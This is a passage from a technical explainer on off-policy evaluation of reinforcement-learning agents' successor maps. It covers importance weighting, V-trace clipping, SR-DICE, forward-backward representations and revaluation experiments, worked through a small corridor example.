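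Weighting by ρ replaces the habit's choice at s with the alternative's, on average over the habit's actions. Later choices need no weights in this update because M(s′, :) is being corrected in the same way. In a table, the rows therefore settle at the alternative policy's map. In the corridor, a left turn has ρ = 0 and changes nothing, while a right turn has ρ = 10, so the learning rate α has to be small. If α is above 0.1, the row overshoots its target, and if α is above 0.2, each right turn moves it further from the target. A learner that also uses eligibility traces has to multiply the trace by the ratio at every step, which brings back the long products.

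A learner with a state-action map can do without weights. It bootstraps from the alternative policy's next action, as in the replay updates described earlier. Once the data contain one right turn from each room, the row for "right" at x1 gives G an entry of 0.9, the row for "right" at x0 gives it 0.81, and further data change neither. The habit supplies both turns within 459 episodes with 99% probability. (The weighted row update has the same advantage in this corridor, since every update that counts has the same target.)

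This exactness depends on the corridor being deterministic. If "right" sometimes failed, the learner would have to average over several attempts, and if states shared features, the same updates could diverge. But even without determinism, bootstrapping has a second advantage, because no single episode has to contain the whole path. If episodes in the five-turn corridor start in random rooms, about 44 visits to a room give a 99% chance of seeing a right turn there, whereas an episode that starts at the entrance goes all the way to G one time in 100,000.

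Precup and colleagues also proposed an intermediate method, *tree backup*. It follows the recorded path but, at each step, uses the learner's current predictions for the actions the agent did not take. It weights each recorded action by its probability under the alternative policy, without dividing by its probability under the habit. They compared the methods on 100 randomly built worlds, each with 100 states, using an alternative policy that chose the first of two actions 80% of the time and habits that chose it 50% or 20% of the time. Plain importance sampling was slow and noisy. Tree backup was the most accurate under both habits over the medium and long run, up to 1,000 episodes.

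### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Only *self-normalised* importance sampling beat tree backup, narrowly and on small numbers of episodes. It divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of episodes. For "always right" in the corridor, it gives exactly 0.81 as soon as one episode reaches G. Before that it gives 0/0, so it is obvious that there is no estimate yet.

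An alternative policy that goes right 90% of the time shows the more usual behaviour. Its correct entry for G is 0.6561. An episode that goes straight home has weight 1/9, one that turns back at x1 has weight 1, and one that reaches G has weight 81. If 90 episodes out of 100 go straight home, the estimates are as follows:

| Episodes that reach G | Ordinary estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|
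| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 1.312 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 1.968 | 0.757 |

G is two steps away, so its entry can't exceed 0.81 under any policy, but the ordinary estimate soon does. The self-normalised estimate never exceeds this limit, because it is an average of outcomes that occurred. It is biased, however, and averages only about 0.44 over many sets of 100 episodes. This bias disappears as the data grow.

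The trade is usually worth making. In *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026), normalising reduced the mean squared error on four simulated robot tasks by factors of roughly 690 to 2,300, in one case from 204.38 to 0.2364.

### Clipping the weights

Another way to limit large ratios is to cap them. The best-known example is V-trace, from *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018). In that system, many copies of an agent collect experience while a central learner keeps updating the policy, so the data always come from a slightly outdated version of the policy. V-trace replaces each ratio π/μ with min(c, π/μ), where c is the cap.

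The cap changes the answer as well as the noise. Espeholt and colleagues show that, in a table, learning settles on the values of a different policy, which picks each action in proportion to

min(c · μ(a | s), π(a | s))

The result also applies to successor maps, since each column of a map is a value function. Suppose the alternative goes right 90% of the time, the habit goes right 10% of the time and the clip is 1. The smaller of the two policies' probabilities is 0.1 for "right", from the habit, and 0.1 for "left", from the alternative. The two actions therefore get equal weight, and the learned map describes an agent that goes right half the time, which neither policy does.

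| Clip | Policy the map describes | Entry for G from x0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Right 10% of the time | 0.0081 |
| 1 | Right 50% | 0.2025 |
| 2 | Right 67% | 0.36 |
| 5 | Right 83% | 0.5625 |
| 9 or more | Right 90% | 0.6561 |

More data will not move 0.2025 closer to 0.6561, because 0.2025 is the correct entry for the policy in its row. The map also does not record which clip the learner used.

V-trace was designed to correct small lags, where clipping adds little error. If the habit goes right 89% of the time and the alternative 90%, a clip of 1 gives the map for a policy that goes right 89.9% of the time. Clipping also leaves the final answer for "always right" unchanged, because "left" has a ratio of zero and only "right" contributes. V-trace also caps the ratios that carry corrections back along a path, but this second cap affects only how fast the learner converges. *Emphatic Algorithms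 for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, with shared features, V-trace can be as unstable as ordinary importance sampling.

Some methods choose the intermediate policy explicitly. *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* (He, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds. A *mixture* has a fixed chance of following the alternative at each step, regardless of earlier steps, and otherwise follows the habit. An *excursion* starts with the alternative and has a fixed chance of continuing with it at each step. In its simplest form, it never goes back to the alternative after returning to the habit, which makes it a k-step expedition of random length. With "always right" as the alternative and both chances set to one half, the entry for G is 0.245 under the mixture and 0.2268 under the excursion.

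He and colleagues prove that the clipped version of their method converges in the tabular case, while unclipped ratios have no such guarantee over multi-step paths. They also trained simulated dogs and humanoids on seven control tasks. When the learner reused its data heavily, correcting fully to the alternative policy was unstable, and making no correction was stable but very slow. Intermediate settings did better than either. An intermediate policy can be a good training target, but an observer who wants a prediction for the alternative policy still has to allow for the difference between the two.

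### Weighting by long-run frequencies

Path weights can be huge even when nothing needs correcting. Imagine 20 rooms in a row, each with two doors that both lead to the next room. The habit picks a door at random and the alternative always takes the left one. The two policies visit the same rooms at the same times, so their state maps are identical. Yet the only path the alternative would follow has a weight of about a million and appears in about one in a million episodes under the habit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same problem in general terms, noting that data from random behaviour ought to be enough to evaluate any policy, but importance sampling still has exponential variance when that policy is deterministic.

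The waste comes from treating every route to a room as different. *Marginalised* importance sampling ignores the route and weights each recorded move by

d′(s, a) / d(s, a)

Here d′(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the alternative policy takes a in s, and d(s, a) is the same quantity for the data. Papers usually rescale both so that they sum to 1. In the 20 rooms, the ratio d′(s, a)/d(s, a) for the left door is 2 in every room, however long the row is. In the corridor, this method has no advantage over weighting the path, because there is only one way into x1. The ratio for going right there is 0.9/0.009 = 100, the same as the path's weight.

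The weights still require d′, which equals the alternative policy's expected visits to s, an entry in its successor map, multiplied by π(a | s). *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2021) uses this fact in its method, SR-DICE. In the tabular case, the method learns the alternative policy's map by temporal-difference learning, using next actions chosen by that policy. It then averages the rows for the starting states, multiplies by π(a | s) and divides by each state-action pair's share of the data.

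For larger worlds, SR-DICE finds the ratios by minimisation. The expression ½mx² − nx is lowest at x = n/m, so if m is a state-action pair's share of the data and n is its share of the alternative policy's time, the best x is the ratio needed. The data supply the first term directly. The second, summed over all pairs, is the long-run average of x under the alternative policy. Successor features give this average without anyone running the policy, by treating x as a reward. SR-DICE therefore trains a network to describe state-action pairs by features, learns the alternative policy's successor features, and then fits one set of linear weights. Earlier methods had to solve a much less stable problem in which two functions are optimised against each other.

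Fujimoto and colleagues prove from this formula that weighting every reward in the data by these ratios gives exactly the same value as multiplying the successor map by the average rewards, even if the map is wrong. All the difficulty is therefore in learning the map. An observer who wanted the map in the first place can't use the ratios to avoid learning it or to check it independently.

Their experiments support this. The first tests on simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine used 500,000 recorded moves from a habit close to the alternative policy, and a harder set used 50,000 moves from a habit that acted at random a fifth of the time. SR-DICE was more accurate than two earlier ratio methods in nearly every case, but in the harder setting ordinary temporal-difference learning of values was the most accurate on every robot. On Atari games the earlier ratio methods diverged, often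 with errors many orders of magnitude too large, while SR-DICE stayed stable. On most of the games, however, a naive baseline that used the habit's own return as the estimate beat every method by a fairly wide margin. The habit there was the alternative policy with 10% random actions, so its return was already close to the alternative policy's, and the learned corrections added more error than they removed.

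Fujimoto and colleagues also tested the ratios on 1,000 random reward functions, checking the ratios against the returns the alternative policy earned when they ran it. This test is more relevant to predictive maps because ratios that are right for only one reward would fail it. SR-DICE did better than the other ratio methods on over 80% of the functions, and on over 98% for the humanoid, the hardest robot.

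### Ratios for many policies at once

SR-DICE needs a new map for each alternative policy. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) start from a forward-backward model, which has already learned successor measures in factorised form for a family of policies, each with its own numerical code. The model expresses future visits as a density relative to the data. They show that averaging this density over the starting states and multiplying by 1 − γ gives the long-run ratio, so the model can produce the ratio for any policy in the family without further training.

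They use the ratios to choose a policy for a new task. The usual procedure computes a code directly from the rewards in the recorded data, which favours a code that explains the rewards where data are plentiful. Their method starts from that code and adjusts it to raise the ratio-weighted reward. It keeps the ratios positive, rescales them to average 1, clips them, and penalises codes that are far from the starting one.

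On 16 simulated control tasks, the average score rose from 592.5 with the usual procedure to 627.2 with the new method. On one of those tasks, making a four-legged robot walk, another method scored 600 and the new method scored 411. On a harder set of mazes and manipulation problems, the average success rate went from 0.45 to 0.47, a small change given that results on several of the mazes varied by 0.2 or 0.3.

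These figures all measure how well the chosen policy performed. Asadulaev and colleagues did not report how close the ratios came to the true ones, and a search needs only ratios good enough to rank policies. They acknowledge that the ratios inherit any error in the factorised model. The identity is sound, but these scores are weak evidence that the ratios give accurate forecasts.

### When nobody knows the habit

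Ordinary importance weights divide by μ(a | s), which an observer may not know but can estimate from how often the agent took each action in each state. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating μ from the same data often gave a lower error than using its true values.

The corridor shows why. Suppose two episodes out of 100 reach G by chance, when only one is expected. With the true habit, the path to G has a weight of 100, and the estimate for "always right" is 1.62. With observed frequencies, the path's weight is one over the fraction of episodes that followed it, which is 50. This lower weight offsets the extra episode, so the estimate is 0.81.

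That works only if the estimate matches the data at hand. A systematic error in the estimate compounds along the path. If an observer estimates the habit's chance of going right as 0.09 instead of 0.1, every right turn inflates the weight by a ninth, so the answer is 23% too high after two right turns and about eight times the correct value after 20. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves that the bias can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

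*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) includes a severe test of importance weighting, on simulated robots with 1,000-step episodes. A network estimated the behaviour policy by learning to imitate the recorded actions. Although nine in ten of those actions came from the policy being evaluated, the products of ratios still shrank towards zero or became extremely large, and the estimates were unreliable.

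Tree backup and SR-DICE don't use the behaviour policy's action probabilities, so they are better suited to a replay buffer filled by many old policies, or to an agent whose choices depend on its memory.

### Actions the agent never took

None of these methods can make up for missing data. The agent in the earlier example goes right one time in ten at x0 but never at x1, so the ratio for going right at x1 has a zero denominator and never enters the weight of a recorded path. Every recorded path has weight 0 for "always right", so the ordinary estimate for G is 0 however many episodes are recorded.

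This is a failure of *coverage*, the condition that the data contain the states and actions the alternative policy would use. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses long-run ratios to evaluate one policy from data collected under others. It must assume that every state-action pair the evaluated policy can reach has a positive probability in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues' guarantee for their ratios needs the same assumption. Bootstrapping also fails without coverage, because the row for an untried action keeps its initial values.

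The average weight can reveal a gap in coverage if the weights are not normalised. Under full coverage the weights average 1, but for the policy that goes right 90% of the time they average only 0.19. The missing 0.81 is the probability that this policy goes right twice, which never happens in the data. The ordinary estimate for home is still correct, at 0.1629, because the data contain every path there. Self-normalising hides the gap by forcing the average weight to 1. It also divides the estimate for home by 0.19, which gives 0.857, as though the agent always went home.

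The average weight can also be low by chance. In the original corridor, where the agent does go right at x1 one time in ten, 100 episodes that all miss G give weights averaging about 0.2 for the same policy. More data would eventually distinguish a rare action from one the agent never takes.

Asadulaev and colleagues set the ratio to zero wherever there are no data. This is meant to be a cautious way to choose policies, because the estimate leaves out rewards that nobody has seen. It also leaves out unseen harm, so a pit beyond x1 would not lower the estimate.

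Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that, without coverage, the data can only narrow the answer to a range, whose width depends on what else the observer assumes. For the policy that goes right 90% of the time, the entry for G could be anything from 0, if going right at x1 leads elsewhere, to 0.6561, if it always leads to G. Narrowing that range requires outside knowledge or an agent that goes right at x1.

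## Maps that take the policy as an input

Bootstrapping and importance weighting each produce a map for one alternative policy, and must be repeated for any other. A learner can instead prepare maps for many policies in advance, so that the observer specifies both a policy and a state. This makes explicit which policy an entry assumes, such as the 0.81 for G.

### A library of maps

The simplest version stores a separate map for each of several policies. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, built such a library out of successor features and gave a rule for acting on it, called *generalised policy improvement*. Suppose a new reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w. If ψᵢ(s, a) is the list of successor features for the i-th stored policy, that policy's action values for the new reward are Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a)ᵀw.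 In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value in any of the maps:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library, from every state. The proof is the same as for the policy improvement theorem, but starts from the best stored value in each state instead of one policy's value.

With a reward of 1 at home and 2 at G, the habit's map gives "right" a value of 0.891 at x0 and "left" a value of 0.9, so an agent with only that map goes home. If the library also holds the map for "always right", which gives "right" a value of 1.62 there, the agent goes right in both rooms.

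The values in the library are still those of the stored policies, though, and the agent may be following none of them. Suppose the only reward is 1 at G, and the library holds the habit and a policy that goes right half the time. Their values for "right" at x0 are 0.081 and 0.405. The agent goes right in both rooms and earns 0.81, twice the higher of those values.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far such an agent can fall short of the best policy. Part of the bound comes from errors in the learned maps and part from rewards that the features can't express. The rest depends on how far the new reward's weights are from the nearest weights for which the library has a policy, and the agent can reduce that part only by storing more policies.

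### Naming a policy by the reward it suits

One network could replace the library if it took the policy as an input. A full policy, however, is a list of probabilities for every state, which is a very large input and an even larger space to search. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, used the reward weights for which a policy is best as its name. Their *universal successor features* ψ(s, a, w) describe the policy

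π_w(s) = argmaxₐ ψ(s, a, w)ᵀw

Given a new reward, the agent fits it by linear regression as a weighted sum of the features and uses the fitted weights as w.

The weights z that specify the policy can differ from the weights w that describe the reward. The value of that policy for that reward is ψ(s, a, z)ᵀw, so an observer can ask how an agent built for one task would do at another. Some training methods don't support this use. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, trained successor features only through ψ(s, a, z)ᵀz, each policy's value for its own reward, because the agent needs nothing else to choose actions. They found that this improved performance, but it constrains only one weighted sum of the entries for each policy. In the corridor, with a reward of 2 at G and 1 at home, the correct entries after "right" at x0 are 0.81 for G and 0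 for home, which give a value of 1.62. Entries of 0.405 and 0.81 give the same value, so the loss is the same for both pairs.

In *Successor Feature Sets*, Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) represent, for each state, the whole set of successor features that any policy could achieve. In the corridor, each policy can be plotted as a point using its entries for G and home, starting from x0. These points fill a triangle with corners at (0.81, 0) for always going right, (0, 0.81) for going right and then turning back, and (0, 0.9) for going straight home. The habit is inside the triangle, at (0.0081, 0.8829). For any rewards at G and home, some corner is at least as good as every other point, so the set gives the best policy for a new reward while still including the other policies. Computing the sets takes a lot of computation. Brantley and colleagues computed them exactly in small, known environments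 and did not expect their implementation to scale to large, unknown ones.

### The forward-backward factorisation

Successor features require a person or another learning method to supply the features first. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (Blier, Tallec and Ollivier, 2021) shows how to learn the successor measure directly in general state spaces, without generating trajectories. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) extends this to a family of policies with the *forward-backward representation*.

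It consists of two functions, each of which outputs a list of d numbers. The forward function F takes a state, an action and a code z that names a policy. The backward function B takes a possible future state. Together they give the state-action map of the policy π_z:

M_z(s, a, s′) = F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ρ(s′)

Here ρ is a reference distribution, normally the share of the training data that each state makes up. In a continuous space, the agent almost never visits exactly the same point twice, so FᵀB gives the density of future visits relative to the data. Two further definitions connect codes to behaviour and to rewards:

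π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z)ᵀz

z_r = E[r(s)B(s)], averaging over states drawn from ρ

An exact version for the corridor needs only d = 4. Let ρ be ¼ for each of x0, x1, G and home, and let B(s′) have a 4 in the position for s′ and zeros elsewhere. Then F(s, a, z) is the row of π_z's map, and the code for a reward is the list of rewards. Rewards of 2 at G and 1 at home give the code (0, 0, 2, 1). At x1, "right" is worth 1.8 and "left" 0.9, so the policy for this code goes right, and the row for "right" at x0 has 0.81 for G and 0 for home. If the only reward is 1 at home, the code is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the policy turns back at x1, so the row for "right" at x0 has 0 for G and 0.81 for home.

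### Why an exact factorisation gives the best policy

The value of taking a in s and then following π_z is the map's row multiplied by the rewards:

Q_z(s, a) = Σ M_z(s, a, s′) r(s′) = Σ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′)

The sums run over future states s′. F does not depend on s′, so it comes out of the sum, and what remains is the average of r(s′)B(s′) under ρ, which is z_r. Therefore

Q_z(s, a) = F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r

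This holds for every code z, so the representation can evaluate any policy in its family for any reward. The policy with code z_r has value F(s, a, z_r)ᵀz_r, which is also the quantity it maximises when it picks an action. It therefore always takes the action with the highest value under its own value function.

A policy with that property is optimal, by the policy improvement argument in reverse. If following another policy for one step before returning to π_z never helps, then following it for more steps doesn't help either.

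The conditions on F and B don't involve the reward, so the learner can meet them before anyone specifies a task. Touati and Ollivier also prove a version of the result for approximate maps. If the average error in FᵀB is at most ε for every starting state and action, and no reward exceeds R in size, the policy's value is within 3εR/(1 − γ) of the best. At γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 3R, while no value can exceed 100R.

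The code must also come from the right distribution. Suppose an observer uses the exact corridor representation but estimates z_r from rewards collected under the original habit. In 100 episodes, the habit visits G once and home 99 times, out of 210 total visits. The estimated code has about 0.04 for G and 1.89 for home instead of 2 and 1, so it selects the policy that goes home, even though F and B contain no error. To correct this, Touati and Ollivier first fit the rewards as a weighted sum of B's outputs, then compute the code from the fitted rewards under ρ.

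### The training loss, term by term

For each update, the learner draws a recorded move from s to s₁ by action a, an unrelated state s⁺ from the data, and a random code z. It then uses the current network to choose a next action, a₁ = π_z(s₁). With visits counted from the starting state, the loss is

L = E[(F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s⁺) − γF̄(s₁, a₁, z)ᵀB̄(s⁺))²] − 2E[F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s)]

The squared term pushes the predicted visits to s⁺, after action a in state s, towards γ times the visits predicted from the next state and action. The bars mark target networks.

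The last term raises the prediction for s, the agent's current state, and corresponds to 1ₛ in the recursion for the ordinary map. Without it, the learner could reach zero loss by setting F and B to zero. The term comes from expanding the squared error of the full recursion. ρ cancels in that expansion, so the learner can sample from the data without calculating ρ. Implementations usually add a penalty that keeps B's outputs uncorrelated and on a fixed scale, because doubling F and halving B would leave every prediction unchanged.

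The loss does not use the recorded next action, so the learner avoids the blend of old choices that a replay buffer would otherwise put into a state-action map. But the learner corrects F only at recorded pairs (s, a), while its target uses F̄ at (s₁, a₁), which may not occur in the data. For example, the data may contain no right turn at x1, so no recorded move from x1 will correct the prediction for "right". With the code that puts the reward at G, the policy at x1 takes the action with the higher prediction. If the network extrapolates a high figure for "right", the policy selects it, and x0's row copies 0.9 times that figure.

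Training on many codes makes this worse, since one policy may choose an overestimated action that another would avoid. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that forward-backward models overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, whatever the task, and proposed a version that lowers those values. This can make the agent's choices safer, but the deliberately lowered values still don't predict what lies past x1. Touati and Ollivier note that the definition makes sense only if ρ covers every state the agent can reach.

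Training is also circular, because F determines what π_z does, and what π_z does determines what F should be. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that the standard argument for convergence fails here, because an update can increase the error. Training might still converge for some other reason, so they tested it in a world of three states and three actions, small enough to calculate every successor measure exactly. After 100,000 updates, the error in the predicted visit densities had levelled off at about 0.04. Bootstrapping can't have caused this error, because they used the exact measures as training targets.

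Their alternative removes z from F and takes the next action from the recording. In the same small world, its errors fell below one in ten million within 40,000 updates. It is stable because it returns to a map of the behaviour policy, and the agent then improves that policy once for each new reward. As a forecast of the improved policy, the map has the same faults as the 0.081 in the corridor example.

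### Policies with no code

An exact forward-backward representation describes policies that are best for some reward. In the corridor, if the two actions are never equally good, there are four such policies, because the agent can always go left or always go right in each of the two rooms. "Always right" is one of them, but the habit is not, because a greedy policy takes the better action every time.

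A reward of 1 at both G and home and 0.1 at x1 makes the two actions equally good in both rooms. Every policy is then optimal, so the representation could attach any of them, including the habit, to the code for that reward, but nothing in the loss favours the habit. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, using an example with one state and two actions. A representation there can satisfy every condition and still lack the policy that picks each action half the time.

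Bagatella and colleagues propose adding a bonus for randomness, so that each policy picks actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value, including the bonus. In theory, every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability then has a code. If the bonus equals the entropy of the agent's choice in nats, the corridor's habit is the best policy for rewards of about 2.44 at home, 0 at G and −2.30 at x1. The family can now approach "always right" but never match it exactly. They add that covering all these policies would require infinitely long codes and policy networks flexible enough to express them, so a real model covers fewer.

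Even if a policy has a code, an observer has to find it. The rewards for the habit were easy to work out only because the corridor's layout is known; otherwise the observer has to search. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) searched the codes of trained models for varied, high-scoring behaviour, and found that even random codes produced a wide range of it. Each search ran 200,000 episodes, though the aim was not to match a prescribed policy. An observer who can run that many episodes could instead run the alternative policy and count how often it visits each state.

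The triangle of achievable maps suggests a way to work around the missing codes. Each of the habit's entries is a weighted average of the corresponding entries at the corners, with weights of 0.01 for always going right, 0.09 for going right and then turning back, and 0.9 for going straight home. An observer could therefore rebuild the habit's row for x0 from the maps of three greedy policies. In a finite world, such weights exist for any policy and starting state. They are easy to find in the corridor, where they are products of the habit's probabilities because an episode passes through each room at most once. In most worlds, the observer would need to know where the policy goes to calculate the weights, which is the information the map was supposed to provide.

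The *proto successor measure*, another method that Di Ventura and colleagues review, uses this geometry directly. It writes the map of any policy as a fixed base plus a weighted sum of fixed components. The weights are the policy's code and are not tied to a reward, so the habit has a code too. For a new reward, the agent finds the best weights by solving an optimisation problem, but an observer who starts from a policy still has to work out its weights.

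### What a short code blurs

Touati and Ollivier prove that if B distinguishes actions as well as states, an exact factorisation exists whenever d is at least the number of state-action pairs. Zheng and colleagues show that no smaller d is enough. A maze with 100 squares and four actions therefore needs d = 400, and a continuous world would need an infinite d. Touati and colleagues used d = 50 for their simulated robots and d = 100 for a continuous maze.

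With a smaller d, the model treats any reward uncorrelated with B's outputs as zero. The model tends to keep long-range structure and lose local detail. In a four-room maze, Touati and Ollivier found that an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal. Zheng and colleagues prove that whenever d is too small, the error in the predicted best value is arbitrarily large for some rewards.

A model can produce good policies even when the entries of its map are wrong. Touati and Ollivier give an example with k rooms in a ring, where the agent can move one room either way or stay put. Two numbers per room, the cosine and sine of its position on the circle, are enough to give the best route to every room. In this solution, FᵀB is the cosine of the angle between the agent's next room and the room in question. It is 1 when they coincide and −1 when they are on opposite sides of the ring.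 An agent can't make a negative number of visits, so FᵀB is meaningless as a map of visits even though the policies are optimal. The example shows that a small d can be enough for navigation, but Touati and Ollivier could not show that training would find this solution. In trained models, Bagatella and colleagues found that the visit densities they read from FᵀB were often poor, so they trained a separate generative model of future states to get better ones.

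Blur also arises because expected visits can jump when the reward barely changes. For example, if the reward at home stays at 1 and the reward at G varies, the best policy after "right" at x0 turns back at x1 when G is worth slightly less than 1 and carries on when it is worth slightly more. The entry for G jumps from 0 to 0.81 as its reward crosses 1, while the value of "right" stays at about 0.81. A network whose output varies smoothly with z has to pass through the figures in between, such as 0.4 for G and 0.41 for home. Those entries describe an agent that sometimes turns back at x1 and sometimes carries on, which neither policy does. Their total value is still 0.81, so a test that measured only values or the agent's score would not detect the error.

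### Simulating with a one-step model

A learned one-step model doesn't need an encoding of the policy. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the observer can generate the actions with any rule, including the 10% habit or a policy that depends on memory. Touati and colleagues point out that such a model has much less to learn than their own methods, because one-step transitions don't depend on the policy. Their methods must summarise the long-term future under a wide range of policies, and they leave open how far those methods can scale.

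The usual objection to simulation is that errors accumulate, and Touati and Ollivier cite the difficulty of generating accurate long trajectories as a reason to avoid it. Suppose "right" always succeeds, but a learned model gives it a 98% chance of success and a 2% chance of sending the agent home. For the policy "always right", the model's entry for G is then 4% too low in the two-step corridor and 64% too low in a corridor with 50 turns.

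A map can contain the same error. If 2% of the right turns in the data were wrongly recorded as trips home, a table trained by bootstrapping would converge to exactly the same figures as the one-step model, because bootstrapping passes the error back one room at a time during training. The map's advantage in larger worlds is that an observer doesn't have to feed the network its own predicted states, which can drift away from any in the data.

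Maps are also easier to compress than one-step models. Touati and colleagues note that in a physical system the next state is usually close to the current one, so the one-step transition matrix is close to the identity and a low-rank matrix approximates it poorly. Over many steps the differences between starting points fade, and fewer numbers capture most of what remains. Compression, however, discards the short-range differences that show what each action does. An observer can invert an exact state-action map to recover the one-step model and then simulate the habit, but a map compressed to 50 numbers may not keep enough detail for that.

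Both approaches depend on which actions the data include. If the agent never went right at x1, a one-step model also has to extrapolate the result of that action, and a simulation of "always right" uses that guess on its second step.

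## Revaluation experiments with simulated agents and with people

An agent that simulates the future from a one-step model and an agent that looks it up in a stored map can make the same choices as long as nothing changes. To tell them apart, researchers change something far from where the agent must choose, then observe its choice. These *revaluation* experiments descend from Edward Tolman's work with rats in mazes in the first half of the twentieth century. They provide much of the behavioural evidence that people and animals store predictive maps, and researchers can also use them to find out which policy such a map assumes.

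### A distant change and an unpractised choice

In a revaluation experiment, an agent first learns a task from its starting point. The experimenter then places it partway through the task, where something has changed, and lets it learn about the change. Finally, the agent returns to the start and makes a choice, without having travelled from there to the change. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers traditionally took success in such tests as a sign of planning with a model. If the agent stores only the values of its starting options, those values don't reflect the change, because it hasn't revisited those options since.

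Experimenters make three kinds of change. *Reward revaluation* changes the reward at a place the agent already expects to reach. *Transition revaluation* changes where an action leads. *Policy revaluation* also changes a reward, but at a place the agent has learned not to visit, so the agent can collect it only by acting differently on the way.

The corridor with a reward of 1 at home gives an example of policy revaluation. Suppose the experimenter places the agent in G a few times, and it finds a reward of 2 there. Back in x0, an agent using the habit's map values x1 at 0.99 and goes home, because the map reflects the habit of turning back at x1. If the habit had been to go right at x1 nine times in ten, the same discovery would have been a reward revaluation. The agent would have valued x1 at 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71 and gone right. Whether an experiment tests reward revaluation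 or policy revaluation therefore depends on the policy behind the map as well as on the world.

A transition revaluation needs a longer corridor, because an agent that compares the rows of neighbouring rooms will notice a change one step ahead. Suppose an agent that always goes right reaches G in five moves to the right, and a wall then blocks the way into G. The experimenter puts the agent in the last room until it has learned that it can't get through. The entry for G in that room's row falls from 0.9 to 0. The second room's row still has 0.6561 for G, so the agent at the entrance still goes right, towards the wall.

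### SR-TD, SR-MB and SR-Dyna

Russek and colleagues ran these tests on three learners that keep a successor representation in different ways. *SR-TD* is Dayan's original learner, which updates a state's row only when the agent leaves that state. *SR-MB* (MB for "model-based") stores where each action leads and, separately, how often it has been taking each action. Before every choice, it combines the two into a transition matrix and computes a new map by matrix inversion. *SR-Dyna* keeps a state-action map and, between choices, replays remembered moves using the greedy next action described earlier.

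All the tests used mazes on a 10-by-10 grid. In the latent-learning test, the agent wandered at random for 25,000 steps and then made 20 single-step visits to a square that now held a reward of 10. In the detour test, it explored for 10,000 steps, travelled to a reward five times, and then tried 40 times to walk through a new wall from the square beside it. The policy test began with latent learning, after which the agent made 20 trips to the reward from two alternating starting points. Finally, the agent started on a different square and learned that this square held a reward of 20.

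Russek and colleagues ran each learner 500 times and checked whether the median values implied the best route from the start:

| Learner | Latent learning | Detour | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-TD | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| SR-MB | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| SR-Dyna, 10,000 replayed moves | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| SR-Dyna, 10 replayed moves | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Dyna-Q, 10,000 replayed moves | Pass | Pass | Pass |
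| Dyna-Q, 10 replayed moves | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Dyna-Q is an older learner that replays moves to update action values directly, without a map. Bad parameter settings could make an otherwise successful learner fail, but none of the settings tested made a failing learner succeed.

SR-TD passes the latent-learning test partly because the agent explored by random walk, which visits every part of the maze. The row for the start square therefore had an entry for the rewarded square before any reward was there. In the policy test, the 20 trips then taught the agent to head away from the corner where the larger reward would appear, and the entries for that corner shrank. SR-TD fails the detour test for the same reason as the agent in the five-turn corridor.

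SR-MB has learned where every action leads and what the new reward is, which is enough to pass the policy test. It could work out the best policy first and then compute the map for that policy. Russek and colleagues ruled this out because they suppose that the cortex predicts future states and passes its predictions to the striatum, a deeper brain structure that attaches value to them. Information about reward would then arrive too late to influence the map. If this theory of the brain's wiring is wrong, SR-MB might not fail the test.

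SR-Dyna avoids this limit because its replay happens between choices, when the learner can use rewards to pick the next action. But it needs a lot of replay. A 10-by-10 maze has at most 400 pairs of square and move, so 10,000 replayed moves cover each pair at least 25 times on average. Ten replayed moves can't carry a correction back along a whole route. SR-Dyna's sampling also favoured recent memories of each move, which helps when a new wall forces a detour, because older memories of the blocked move still lead through the wall.

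The comparison with Dyna-Q suggests an experiment that prevents replay. An agent with a predictive map should then still handle reward changes but not transition or policy changes, while an agent with only stored values should handle none of the three. Russek and colleagues point out that existing studies can't distinguish these possibilities. Rats learned mazes more slowly when experimenters interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity in which replay occurs, but this interruption would slow both kinds of learner in an unchanging maze.

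### How exploration shapes later learning

In the latent-learning simulations, the agent explored at random, but the experimenter's procedure partly determines how real animals explore. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, modelled two rat studies in which this made a difference.

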